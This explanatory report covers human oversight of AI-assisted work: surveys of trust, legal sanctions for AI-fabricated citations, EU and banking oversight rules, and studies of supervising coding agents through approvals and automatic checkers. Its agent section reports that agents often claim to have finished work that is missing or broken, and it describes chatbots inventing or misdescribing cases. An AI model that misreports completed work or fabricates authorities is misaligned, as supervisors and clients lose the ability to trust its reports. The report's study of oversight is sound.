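Young workers trust AI less than their reputation suggests. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, in which 69% of those with jobs trusted work done without AI more than AI-assisted work. About half of all respondents used generative AI every week, so their distrust wasn't simply due to unfamiliarity. In a separate Charter survey of 5,002 American desk workers who use AI, about a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement on work decisions, compared with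 16.3% of non-managers.

These figures are a reason to worry less that juniors will pass on too much trust in the tools. An associate could help an overconfident partner just by showing her the last five times a chatbot misled him. But a supervisor can distrust a tool without knowing where it fails. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's errors mainly became more likely to reject its correct answers.

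Some supervisors use AI output they already doubt, so another lesson on how chatbots go wrong won't help them much. In the Charter survey, 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-checked AI output, compared with 71% of workers, yet executives were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, told Batchelder that executives are probably less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

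Juniors in 2026 probably understand the tools' accuracy better than the consultants who were interviewed did, though nobody seems to have repeated the interviews to check. Experience is less likely to change juniors' focus on routines and single projects, because that focus came largely from their position in the firm. Most juniors still have no say in which tools the firm buys or how it sets them up.

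### Inverted apprenticeship

Senior experts often have reasons to avoid even a good training course. In *Inverted Apprenticeship*, Beane and Anthony (2024) studied urological surgeons and investment bankers as new technologies arrived. The senior people were busy solving complex problems with older methods, and they were responsible for training others. They were also past the career stage when people normally train, and they faced pressure not to be seen spending time on training.

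Senior experts learned from juniors through what Beane and Anthony call an "inverted apprenticeship". The experts struggle with the technology in real work and change how they work with juniors so that they gain practical skill while staying in charge. Beane and Anthony identify four ways of arranging this, which they call seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting.

All four let senior people keep or improve their position, but the skill they gained varied widely. A firm therefore can't assume that a partner who has kept her authority has learned the tool. Most also harmed the learning of the most junior staff, who were supposed to be developing expertise by working with their seniors.

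Beane's earlier research on surgical robots helps explain how trainees can lose chances to practice. In open surgery, a trainee takes on more of each operation as their skill grows. A robot lets one surgeon control the instruments from a console, so the trainee has less to do. *Shadow Learning* (2018) compares robotic and traditional surgery over two years at five sites and adds interviews about training at 13 leading teaching hospitals. Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot.

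The trainees who succeeded broke with normal practice. They specialised in robotic surgery early and did less general training, rehearsed in abstract ways although their profession prized realism, and operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision. Hospitals neither punished nor forbade this. The profession ended up with overly specialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand.

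A partner and an associate can each use a chatbot at the same time, unlike a surgical robot, so her practice doesn't reduce his. But her attention is still scarce. Beane writes in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Problem Solving* that people learn by struggling near the edge of their ability and recovering from mistakes with limited help. If a partner spends her weekly hour with an associate on prompts instead of his legal reasoning, she may become more fluent while he becomes a worse lawyer. That would also affect later oversight, since some associates will become the partners who review memos.

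### Threats to status

Before generative AI, researchers saw the threat to seniors' status as the main obstacle to their learning from juniors. The CT technologists at Suburban taught radiologists covertly for this reason. In *Moving Violations*, Kellogg, Myers and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when managers make such teaching official.

Researchers spent 20 months observing medical assistants and patient-service staff at five primary care clinics that were introducing new digital technology. Experienced staff normally trained newcomers, which worked well for established tasks. For the new technology, managers chose newer employees as trainers because they seemed to learn quickly and care less about tradition. Walsh writes in *When training for new tech, don't ignore employee hierarchies* that these employees learned a new medical records system at headquarters and went back to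 teach their colleagues.

At three clinics, trainers and trainees competed for status, and the trainees collectively resisted learning. At the other two, managers rotated the trainer's job among employees. Trainees there learned willingly because it let them leave the lower-status trainee group and become trainers.

Rotation was the most prominent difference between the clinics, but five clinics at one company are too few to rule out other explanations. The experienced trainees were also colleagues of their trainers, not their supervisors. A law partner already outranks an associate without taking a turn as trainer, but she may still resist if the lessons imply that her expertise no longer counts.

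Another promising approach Walsh mentions is to identify what senior people know better and have them keep teaching it. A doctor quoted in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* does something like this. She asks trainees what question a patient's case raises and has them put it to OpenEvidence. Then she uses her clinical knowledge to suggest how they should have framed it. The trainees learn to ask better questions, and she sees how the tool responds to good and bad ones without having to pose as a beginner.

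### When the person under review teaches the reviewer

An associate who teaches a partner to check AI-assisted work helps decide how the partner will check the associate's own work. This can cause problems even if the associate is honest. Kellogg told SHRM that the junior consultants saw the risks as easier to address than they thought their managers would. Lifshitz links this to juniors not being accountable for the outcome in the way managers are. Juniors also need their managers to agree on what they may use AI for, which gives them a reason to present the risks as manageable.

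A junior can also have a reason to make AI seem less efficient than it is. The software developer who hid how quickly he had finished an assignment would lose free time if his manager learned how fast the tool was, so he might exaggerate how much checking its code needs.

Shared blind spots may do more damage than self-interest. Suppose an associate checks each memo by searching a database for the cited cases, and teaches the partner to do the same. This catches invented cases but not real ones that the memo misdescribes, like those in *Billups*. The associate has already run the search, so the partner's review adds almost nothing.

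An invented example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose that the associate's drafts contain 100 errors over a year, and that he and the partner would each find 60% of them working alone. If which errors she misses has nothing to do with which he misses, the number left after both have checked is:

100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16

If she has learned to find exactly the errors he finds, 100 × 0.4 = 40 errors remain, the same as if she had not reviewed the drafts. Real pairs will fall between the two cases. The firm could easily overlook the problem, because in either case the partner would find 60% of the errors in a test on the original drafts. To detect it, the firm would have to test her on errors he had missed.

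The partner could avoid some of this by learning from an associate whose work she doesn't review. General Electric's mentors may have had this advantage, since many had only just joined the company, but its executives didn't say whether any mentors worked for the people they taught.

She can also use her own expertise to test what he tells her. If she asks the chatbot about cases she has argued, she can judge the answers without his help, and he only has to show her how to operate it. But she would need to ask a fair number of questions. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and she could easily conclude that the tool was safe.

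## What do courts and regulators expect of a supervisor who does not know the tool?

American courts expect a supervising lawyer to read the work and check its citations, and a partner can do both without knowing anything about AI. Some rules also call for knowledge of the technology. One New York judge has held that a lawyer who can't use a tool can't properly supervise someone who uses it. The European Union and US bank regulators have said that people who check certain automated systems must be competent to do so.

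### The duty to supervise

Each US state sets its own rules for lawyers, and most follow models written by the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's *Rule 5.1* (2019) requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the professional rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that this person follows them. A supervisor is also responsible for someone else's violation if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. The ABA's *Rule 5.3* applies the same test to a lawyer's responsibility for violations by paralegals and other staff who are not lawyers.

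The last of these duties depends on what the supervisor knew. A partner who doesn't know that a memorandum contains an invented case hasn't approved the invention, though she may still have failed to make reasonable efforts. New York's version, as Kevins quotes it in *Cassata*, is stricter because it also covers violations that a supervisor should have known about. It bases the required amount of supervision on the junior's experience and the likelihood of ethical problems. A partner who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases could easily underestimate that likelihood.

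A separate rule, 1.1, requires lawyers to be competent, and according to a comment on the rule, they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advice and does not bind courts. Under the opinion, lawyers need not become AI experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool they use can and can't do. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure their staff are trained in it. A partner could arguably meet the opinion's standard for supervisors by sending her associates on a course without taking it herself.

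Kevins went further in *Cassata* and held that the supervising attorney had breached the duties of competence and supervision, partly because he didn't know how to use his firm's recently acquired AI version of Westlaw, a legal database. She fined him and the associate $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 of the other side's costs. She recommended courses on AI but didn't require them.

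The ruling is the clearest statement so far that a supervisor's lack of fluency with AI can itself be a breach of duty, but the facts of the case illustrate this poorly. The associate denied using AI and said she had copied the text from another firm's brief on Westlaw. If that was true, even a supervisor who knew the AI tool perfectly would have had no session to inspect. He would have needed to look up the citations, which he could have done without knowing the tool.

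Lawyers who sign a document for a federal court also certify, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. Good faith is no defence if a reasonable lawyer would have checked, and the signer can't pass responsibility for checking to a colleague.

### Hill v. Workday

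Most sanctions for invented citations fall on the person who wrote or signed the document. *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026) is apparently a rare exception. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California penalised Lenden Webb, the owner of a law firm, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

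In July 2025 a lawyer at Webb's firm signed a brief that cited a nonexistent case and misdescribed a real one. Webb's name was also in the signature block. He ignored the court's first demand for an explanation because he hadn't researched or drafted the brief and thought the demand wasn't meant for him. He later admitted that he hadn't read or checked the brief, or supervised his colleague's use of the AI tool. He had worked with her for seven years and had trained her.

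The court required supervising lawyers, at a minimum, to read and understand every filing and check that its citations are accurate. It ordered Webb to pay $1,001 personally and to take at least four hours of live training, split equally between supervising junior staff and using AI ethically. He also had to circulate the order within his firm and pass on the course materials.

Webb knew something about AI's faults. His firm had trained its staff on AI misuse before adopting CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. He had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but he stressed that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the tool could hallucinate. A supervisor more fluent with AI would have discounted that promise, but even one who believed it could have tried to look up the invented case and discovered that it didn't exist.

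The court seems to have seen the problem the same way. Webb described courses, weekly training sessions, citation-checking software and a trip to a technology conference for ten staff. The judge credited these efforts but noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb had described no new procedure for checking citations himself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had earlier sanctioned the colleague, even though it called the record "less than clear" about where the fake citation came from, because her failure to check it was a breach wherever it came from.

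The judge's standing order for lawyers in his court requires anyone who uses AI to draft a filing to have competent training and understand the tool's limitations and risks. *Hill* therefore includes a demand for tool fluency, but the minimum standard for a supervisor doesn't mention AI.

### Smith v. Farwell

In 2024, a supervisor's ignorance of AI earned him some leniency in the Massachusetts case *Smith v. Farwell*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2000 Sanction in Another AI Hallucinated Citation Case* reprints much of the opinion. An associate and two recent law graduates had drafted court papers that cited three invented cases. The lawyer responsible for the papers was unfamiliar with AI and didn't know that it could produce false information or that the associate had used it.

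The supervisor had reviewed the papers for style, grammar and flow. Those are the qualities a language model produces most reliably, so his review was poorly suited to finding a chatbot's errors. He did not check the citations because he knew of no problems with the associate's earlier work.

Judge Brian Davis called the lawyer's failure "categorically unacceptable" but fined him $2,000, which the judge considered mild. He chose that amount partly because the lawyer was unfamiliar with AI and did not know that anyone had used it. He warned that this defence would become less convincing as the dangers became better known.

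Davis held that lawyers must know whether AI is being used to prepare the papers they file. The rule is demanding because a reader generally can't tell from a brief whether its author used AI. The supervisor has to ask, and even an honest answer may be wrong. A table of cases attached to Kevins's ruling includes *Mezu v. Mezu*, in which a Maryland lawyer delegated both drafting and checking to a law clerk. The clerk didn't understand that the systems he used involved AI. The lawyer didn't understand AI either, and admitted that he typically didn't read the cases he cited.

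A supervisor can catch invented cases by checking every citation, even without an answer to Davis's question. Lucian Pera, an ethics lawyer, told the ABA Journal that early in his career he worked for a lawyer who checked associates' work by pulling every cited case from the library. The method long predates chatbots, but it would have worked in *Farwell*.

### Lexos v. Overstock

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the case from the US District Court for the District of Kansas described earlier, an experienced lawyer used ChatGPT for the first time and nobody checked his citations. Five lawyers put their names to two briefs containing false authority. Lexos was suing over patents on changing the image of a computer cursor, and Overstock wanted to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image".

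The lawyer who drafted the response had more than 30 years' experience, and used ChatGPT while his mother and aunt were in hospital. In one request he told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting the other side's motion, with supporting case law. Anyone who knew how language models fail would have been wary of the result, because the request specified the conclusion and left the model to supply the authorities. His colleagues didn't know he had used ChatGPT, but a review of his process that included this prompt would have given them reason to look up every cited case.

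| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Drafted with ChatGPT and didn't check the results | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the case, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead attorney, who managed his firm | Didn't read them | $3,000 and an order to introduce checking procedures |
| Senior counsel at the same firm | Didn't read them, and was on holiday abroad when they were filed | $3,000 |
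| Local counsel | Read them but didn't check citations | $1,000 |
| Associate | Wrote other sections and made minor edits | None |

Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports the local counsel's fine. He came closest of the lawyers to reviewing the drafts. He received them on the day they were due, read them in full and understood the arguments, but no citation caught his attention. Before an earlier filing, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original case and corrected it. His method was to check whatever looked wrong, which works for a colleague's slips but poorly for citations that a chatbot invents and presents in full, without hedging. Although he read the drafts, he caught no more of the invented citations than the two lawyers who read nothing.

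Nobody had asked the associate to check the law, and he had little standing to question such a senior co-counsel. The judge found that the associate had also broken Rule 11, but spared him further sanctions because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

The lead attorney's firm had banned AI, so its lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect its use. The judge replied that a ban without training, enforcement or checking was not enough, especially when the firm worked with outside lawyers whom the ban didn't cover. Policies can fail even within a firm. *Hill* describes *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which a large firm had AI policies and training, but a practice group leader let false citations through because he hadn't checked them.

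The Kansas judge was also less forgiving of ignorance than Davis had been. She said any reasonably competent lawyer should know the risks by now, and she treated the drafter's conduct as worse because he had used a tool he didn't understand. The comparison isn't exact, since the lawyer in *Farwell* hadn't used the tool himself. Even so, a supervisor would be unwise to assume that pleading ignorance will work in 2026 as it did in 2024.

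### What checking the citations would have caught

The Kansas order lists eleven problems in the main brief. They are sorted below by the simplest check that would have revealed each one.

| Check | Problems revealed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each citation in a legal database | 2 | 2 of 11 |
| Search each case for the words the brief attributes to it | 7 | 9 of 11 |
| Read each case and compare it with the brief's account | 2 | 11 of 11 |

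Only one of the eleven problems involved a case that didn't exist, and another was a wrong reference for a real case. A partner who had heard that "AI makes up cases" and checked only for that would have missed most of the problems. An assistant with no legal training could have found seven others with a text search. The last two needed a lawyer, because finding them meant understanding what the courts had decided. None of these checks required any experience with ChatGPT.

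The table slightly overstates how well the text search works. One of the false quotations came with a citation to *Liquid Dynamics*, which the brief said favoured admitting experts who had misread a patent. The appeals court in that case had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence that rested on a wrong reading. A reviewer who deleted the false quotation but kept the citation would have left in the brief a case that helped the other side. The AI subcommittee chair described earlier made much the same mistake.

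### Why sanctions reveal little about subtler errors

Courts punish some errors other than invented cases. In *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers whose briefs contained misattributed quotations and "gross misrepresentations" of real cases, as well as cases that didn't exist. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight faulty authorities when it checked a motion itself. Some didn't support the argument, some came from the wrong jurisdiction, and some were misquoted.

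A judge can prove all of these errors by comparing the brief with the case. A weak argument, or a brief that overlooks the best precedent, gives the judge no such clear proof of error. The defence lawyers who used STAIRS missed about four-fifths of the relevant documents without anyone noticing, and no judge could have sanctioned them for it based on the papers they filed.

An invented example shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose that 300 errors reach the courts, divided equally among three kinds.

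| Kind of error | Errors that reach the courts | Share that someone proves | Errors in the sanctions record | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 100 | 50% | 50 | 82% |
| Real cases misdescribed | 100 | 10% | 10 | 16% |
| Important cases left out | 100 | 1% | 1 | 2% |

Invented cases make up four-fifths of the errors in the sanctions record but only a third of all errors. The record can't show that tool fluency hardly matters for catching omissions or poor reasoning, because the errors in it are ones that a simple lookup would catch. It provides no fair test of how well either fluency or a lookup catches those failures.

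The sanctions record also leaves out supervisors who caught the errors in time, so if fluent partners catch more errors, the record won't show it. The Kansas order cites a database that had collected 509 cases of AI-fabricated authority by November 2025, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed in the same period, or how many of those had a fluent supervisor.

Other legal remedies don't solve this problem. A client who loses because of an overlooked precedent could sue for malpractice, but would first have to discover the omission. Nicole Hyland, another ethics lawyer, told the ABA Journal that the client would also have to prove that they would have won without the firm's negligence.

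Even when errors are easy to prove, the penalties may be too light and unpredictable to change what supervisors do. Rodriguez (2026) reviewed Rule 11 decisions on AI hallucinations and found that judges were inconsistent and that sanctions had failed to deter lawyers. For example, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in violation but didn't fine the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute. The Kansas local counsel also received his drafts on the last day, but he paid $1,000.

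The fines are also small compared with the cost of checking. A partner who bills $500 an hour gives up $1,000 by spending two hours checking a brief, or $50,000 a year if she signs 50 of them. A small chance of a $1,000 fine gives her almost no financial reason to check them all. The risk to her reputation is a much stronger reason, because the damage can last. In *Glenn Wilder and others v. President Fellows of Harvard College and others*, a Massachusetts judge refused to let an out-of-state lawyer appear, partly because the lawyer had let unreviewed motions go out over his signature in *Wadsworth*.

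### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates in advance who may oversee certain systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 14 is addressed to the companies that develop these systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the design must allow overseers to:

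- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to organisations that use high-risk AI systems. An employer with a high-risk hiring tool must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A human resources director who cannot tell when the tool's rankings are unreliable would probably not meet this standard, however well she knows recruitment, and neither would a data scientist who understands the rankings but has no power to reject one. The Act sets no examination or minimum number of training hours, so how much competence is "necessary" depends on the system.

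These two articles would not apply to most of the cases in this section. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a chatbot that helps an associate write a memorandum for a client. Article 4 is much broader. As adopted, it requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that the people who operate those systems for them have enough "AI literacy". A law firm in Paris would have to consider this duty for its associates. It is less clear whether the duty extends to a partner who never uses the tool and only reads the finished memorandum.

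Article 4 took effect in February 2025. Under the original timetable, the main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed replacing employers' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Legislators took up these changes in 2026, so an employer should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original dates or the original Article 4.

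### Effective challenge in banking

In 2011, US bank regulators asked for technical competence in the people who review quantitative models, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on these models. Its guiding principle was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and get the model changed.

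Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives to find fault are stronger when they are separate from the people who built the model. Competence explicitly includes technical knowledge and modelling skill, and reviewers need enough influence to make the bank act on what they find. These requirements correspond fairly closely to the fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of any overseer.

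In the earlier example of the company valued at £120 million, a reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would pass the valuation. To provide effective challenge, the reviewer would need to understand the method well enough to question the tool's use of an average.

The executive who relies on the valuation doesn't need the same skill. The guidance assigns technical review to qualified people and makes senior management responsible for ensuring that the review happens and that the bank acts on it. A senior banker who is far from fluent with the tool can therefore still oversee the work soundly if someone else has the technical competence and she takes that person's objections seriously.

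The 2011 text was not written for language models, so a bank should check its regulators' current guidance before deciding how to review one. Technical competence also helps less with a chatbot, because a reviewer can test it on many examples but can't inspect its reasoning the way they could inspect a formula.

### Demanding results or demanding competence

Rules that demand checked work and rules that demand competent checkers have different weaknesses.

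| Rule | What it demands | How easily an outsider can prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 and the minimum standard in *Hill* | That lawyers read filings and check the citations | Easily, if a citation is false |
| Model Rule 5.1 | Reasonable efforts to supervise | Harder, unless the supervisor did nothing |
| *Cassata* on competence | Ability to use the tool that staff use | Easily, if the supervisor admits it |
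| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained and supported overseers with authority | Hard, because the Act sets no test |
| Bank guidance of 2011 | Independent reviewers with technical skill and influence | Fairly hard, though examiners can inspect the bank's records |

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, not a perfect brief. Almost any reasonable inquiry would catch an invented case, so a brief that cites one almost always violates the rule. This makes the rule easy to enforce, and it lets supervisors decide how to comply, so a partner who dislikes computers can check the cases in a library.

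The same feature limits the rule, which in Ouchi's terms works where the output is easy to measure. A partner who fears only sanctions will check that the cases exist and that the brief describes them accurately, but will have no extra reason to look for what the chatbot left out. A rule about results is hard to enforce for a valuation or a hiring decision, where a wrong answer may never come to light, so the argument for demanding competence is strongest for that kind of work.

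But a competence rule helps only to the extent that competence helps supervisors catch errors, and general AI training is only weakly linked to catching them. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of such training and still did much worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. Webb's two hours of training are unlikely to help him more than the habit of reading what goes out under his name. Because training is easy to certify, firms may also treat the certificate as proof that somebody is checking the work.

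A competence rule would be more useful if it specified the skills each task requires. To check legal citations, a supervisor mainly needs to know that a real case can be cited with a false quotation or a false account of what it decided, and to be able to read the case. Overseeing a bank's model requires, among other things, knowledge of statistics. *Cassata* focuses on whether the supervisor can operate the tool, which is easier to establish but less relevant to catching the errors that occurred.

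The regimes also differ in whether a supervisor may rely on someone else's competence. A bank executive can leave the technical challenge to specialists and remain accountable for the arrangement. A law partner can sensibly have an assistant look up every citation, but if she signs a filing that contains a false one, she is still responsible under Rule 11 for the failure to check.

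## What changes when an AI agent does the work?

When an AI agent does the work, a supervisor has to oversee its actions as well as its output, and there may be nobody who can explain the result to her. A chatbot answers a question and a person decides what to do with the answer, whereas an agent pursues a goal over many steps and can open files, run programs and send messages along the way. If the housing economist's analyst tells an agent to update last year's rental report, the agent might download new rent data, clean it, write code to analyse it, redraw the charts and email a draft to the client, all while the analyst does something else.

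If the agent overwrote the firm's only copy of the old data while preparing the report, no one could tell from reading the report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output can't reliably catch agents' errors, some of which are harmful or irreversible, so people need to supervise agents while they run.

Nearly all the evidence on how people oversee AI agents' work comes from programming, where agents spread first. It probably makes oversight look more effective than it is in other fields, where people can't test the work by running it.

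### Permissions and interruptions

Someone has to decide what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the choices for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The agent can ask for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but people tire of this and stop reading the requests. Users can instead confine it to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm, or turn the requests off. The economist could let an agent read the rent files but not change them, and draft emails but not send them. She doesn't need to understand language models to choose these limits, though she may need someone else to set them up.

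Someone also has to decide when to interrupt the agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Recognising these three most common problems depends on knowing what the work should look like, so the economist could spot many of them if she were watching.

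Usually the analyst, rather than the economist, decides how much freedom the agent gets. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while the type of activity explained about 2%. If analysts vary as much as developers do, two of them doing the same job may give their agents very different amounts of freedom, and the economist won't know unless she asks or sets the limits herself.

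### New and experienced users

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they give it more freedom but also interrupt it more. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A "turn" is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
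| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The product's default settings at the time required approval for every action, so part of the change may just be users learning that they could turn approvals off.

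Approving fewer actions one by one doesn't necessarily weaken oversight, because attention is limited and most actions are harmless. In a separate sample of agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. If a hypothetical agent took 200 actions in a day, four of them dangerous, a supervisor who reviewed every action would give most of their attention to harmless ones.

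| What needs approval | Requests | Dangerous actions among them | Share caught | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Deleting, sending and paying | 10 | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Ten badly chosen actions | 10 | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

A person who reads ten requests carefully stops more than four times as many dangerous actions as one who clicks through 200. But most of this advantage disappears if she asks to see the wrong ten, and choosing well takes some knowledge of what agents do.

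Anthropic's figures can't show whether experienced users catch more errors, because the company counted interruptions rather than errors caught or missed. Many interruptions had nothing to do with mistakes. About 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, or have more to correct because they approve less in advance. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so frequent interruption isn't always a good sign.

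### How well people check requests and plans

In a later experiment that did measure errors, people who approved actions one by one failed to block most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary approval request. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

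An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the checker the default. Even so, it would be hard to defend a policy that relies mainly on a person clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day.

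The checker screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It isn't designed to detect errors such as using the wrong year's rents. A supervisor may be more likely to catch that kind of error by reading the agent's plan before it starts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind, but people evidently engage more with plans. An economist who can't read a command can still see that a plan leaves out the districts with the fewest listings.

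Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that people contribute most when deciding what to do. In about 400,000 sessions, users made roughly 70% of those decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users who seemed to be novices at the task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

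These results favour domain expertise, but Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so one rating may have influenced the other. The expertise rating also depended on how precisely people gave instructions and what they asked the agent to verify, which is partly tool fluency. Work rated a success could still contain errors that nobody noticed.

Knowing the risks doesn't reliably make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how much they approve. Careful code reviewers were only slightly less likely than other developers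 to often approve actions without close review (61% and 67%). A supervisor therefore can't assume that an analyst who checks his results thoroughly also reads what he approves.

### What evidence to accept

An agent typically ends by reporting that the job is done, perhaps with a list of tests it has passed. Neither is strong evidence. In the same survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, but some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

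In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

| Self-rated skill in Python (the programming language used) | Participants | Hidden faults fixed |
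|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents, by contrast, had no detectable relationship with success. This is the closest so far to a direct comparison of domain expertise and tool fluency, and the result favors expertise. But the groups were small, participants rated their own skill, and frequent use of agents is a poor measure of whether someone knows how agents fail. The participants were also directing the agent themselves, not reviewing a colleague's work.

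Participants who missed a fault rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so confidence was of little use as a warning. An analyst who says he is sure about an agent's work may be sincere and still wrong. Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

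### When the person presenting the work can't explain it

A supervisor who doesn't know the tool can question the person who used it, but this works only if that person understands the result. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested how well developers understand code they have just written with AI. Most of the 69 participants were students; eight were researchers and 14 were professional developers. Each did one programming task with AI tools and one without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. They then answered questions about their own code, and could look at it but not ask an AI about it.

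| Median result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the work (out of 100) | 84 | 35 |
| Questions answered correctly | 87.5% | 100% |

Using AI more than doubled how much people finished but somewhat reduced how well they understood it. It lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, after adjustment for differences between tasks and participants. Most people could still explain most of their code.

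The loss was much larger when students wrote tests for an existing program, the task where AI also helped the most. Those who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't. Only 12 students did this task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that understanding may suffer most when the tool does most of the task, which is how people use agents. All the programs were small, and the questions came straight after the task. An analyst who gave an agent a goal and came back an hour later might do worse, especially if the economist asked about the work a month afterwards.

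A few questions can expose a serious loss of understanding. If each answer is independent, someone who can answer 93% of questions has about a 70% chance of getting five in a row right (0.93⁵), while someone who can answer 55% has about a 5% chance. But Martin-Lopez and colleagues could mark the answers because they could read the code. The economist could judge an analyst's explanation of why rents rose, but not of how the agent's code handled missing data.

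If the employee admits he doesn't know, his supervisor has at least learned that nobody has checked that part. She can have him work it out before she signs, or redo it in a simpler way that he can explain. Either option uses up some of the time the agent saved. If he gets an explanation from the agent and repeats it to her, she may think he understands the work when he has only given her more output to check.

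### Scalable oversight

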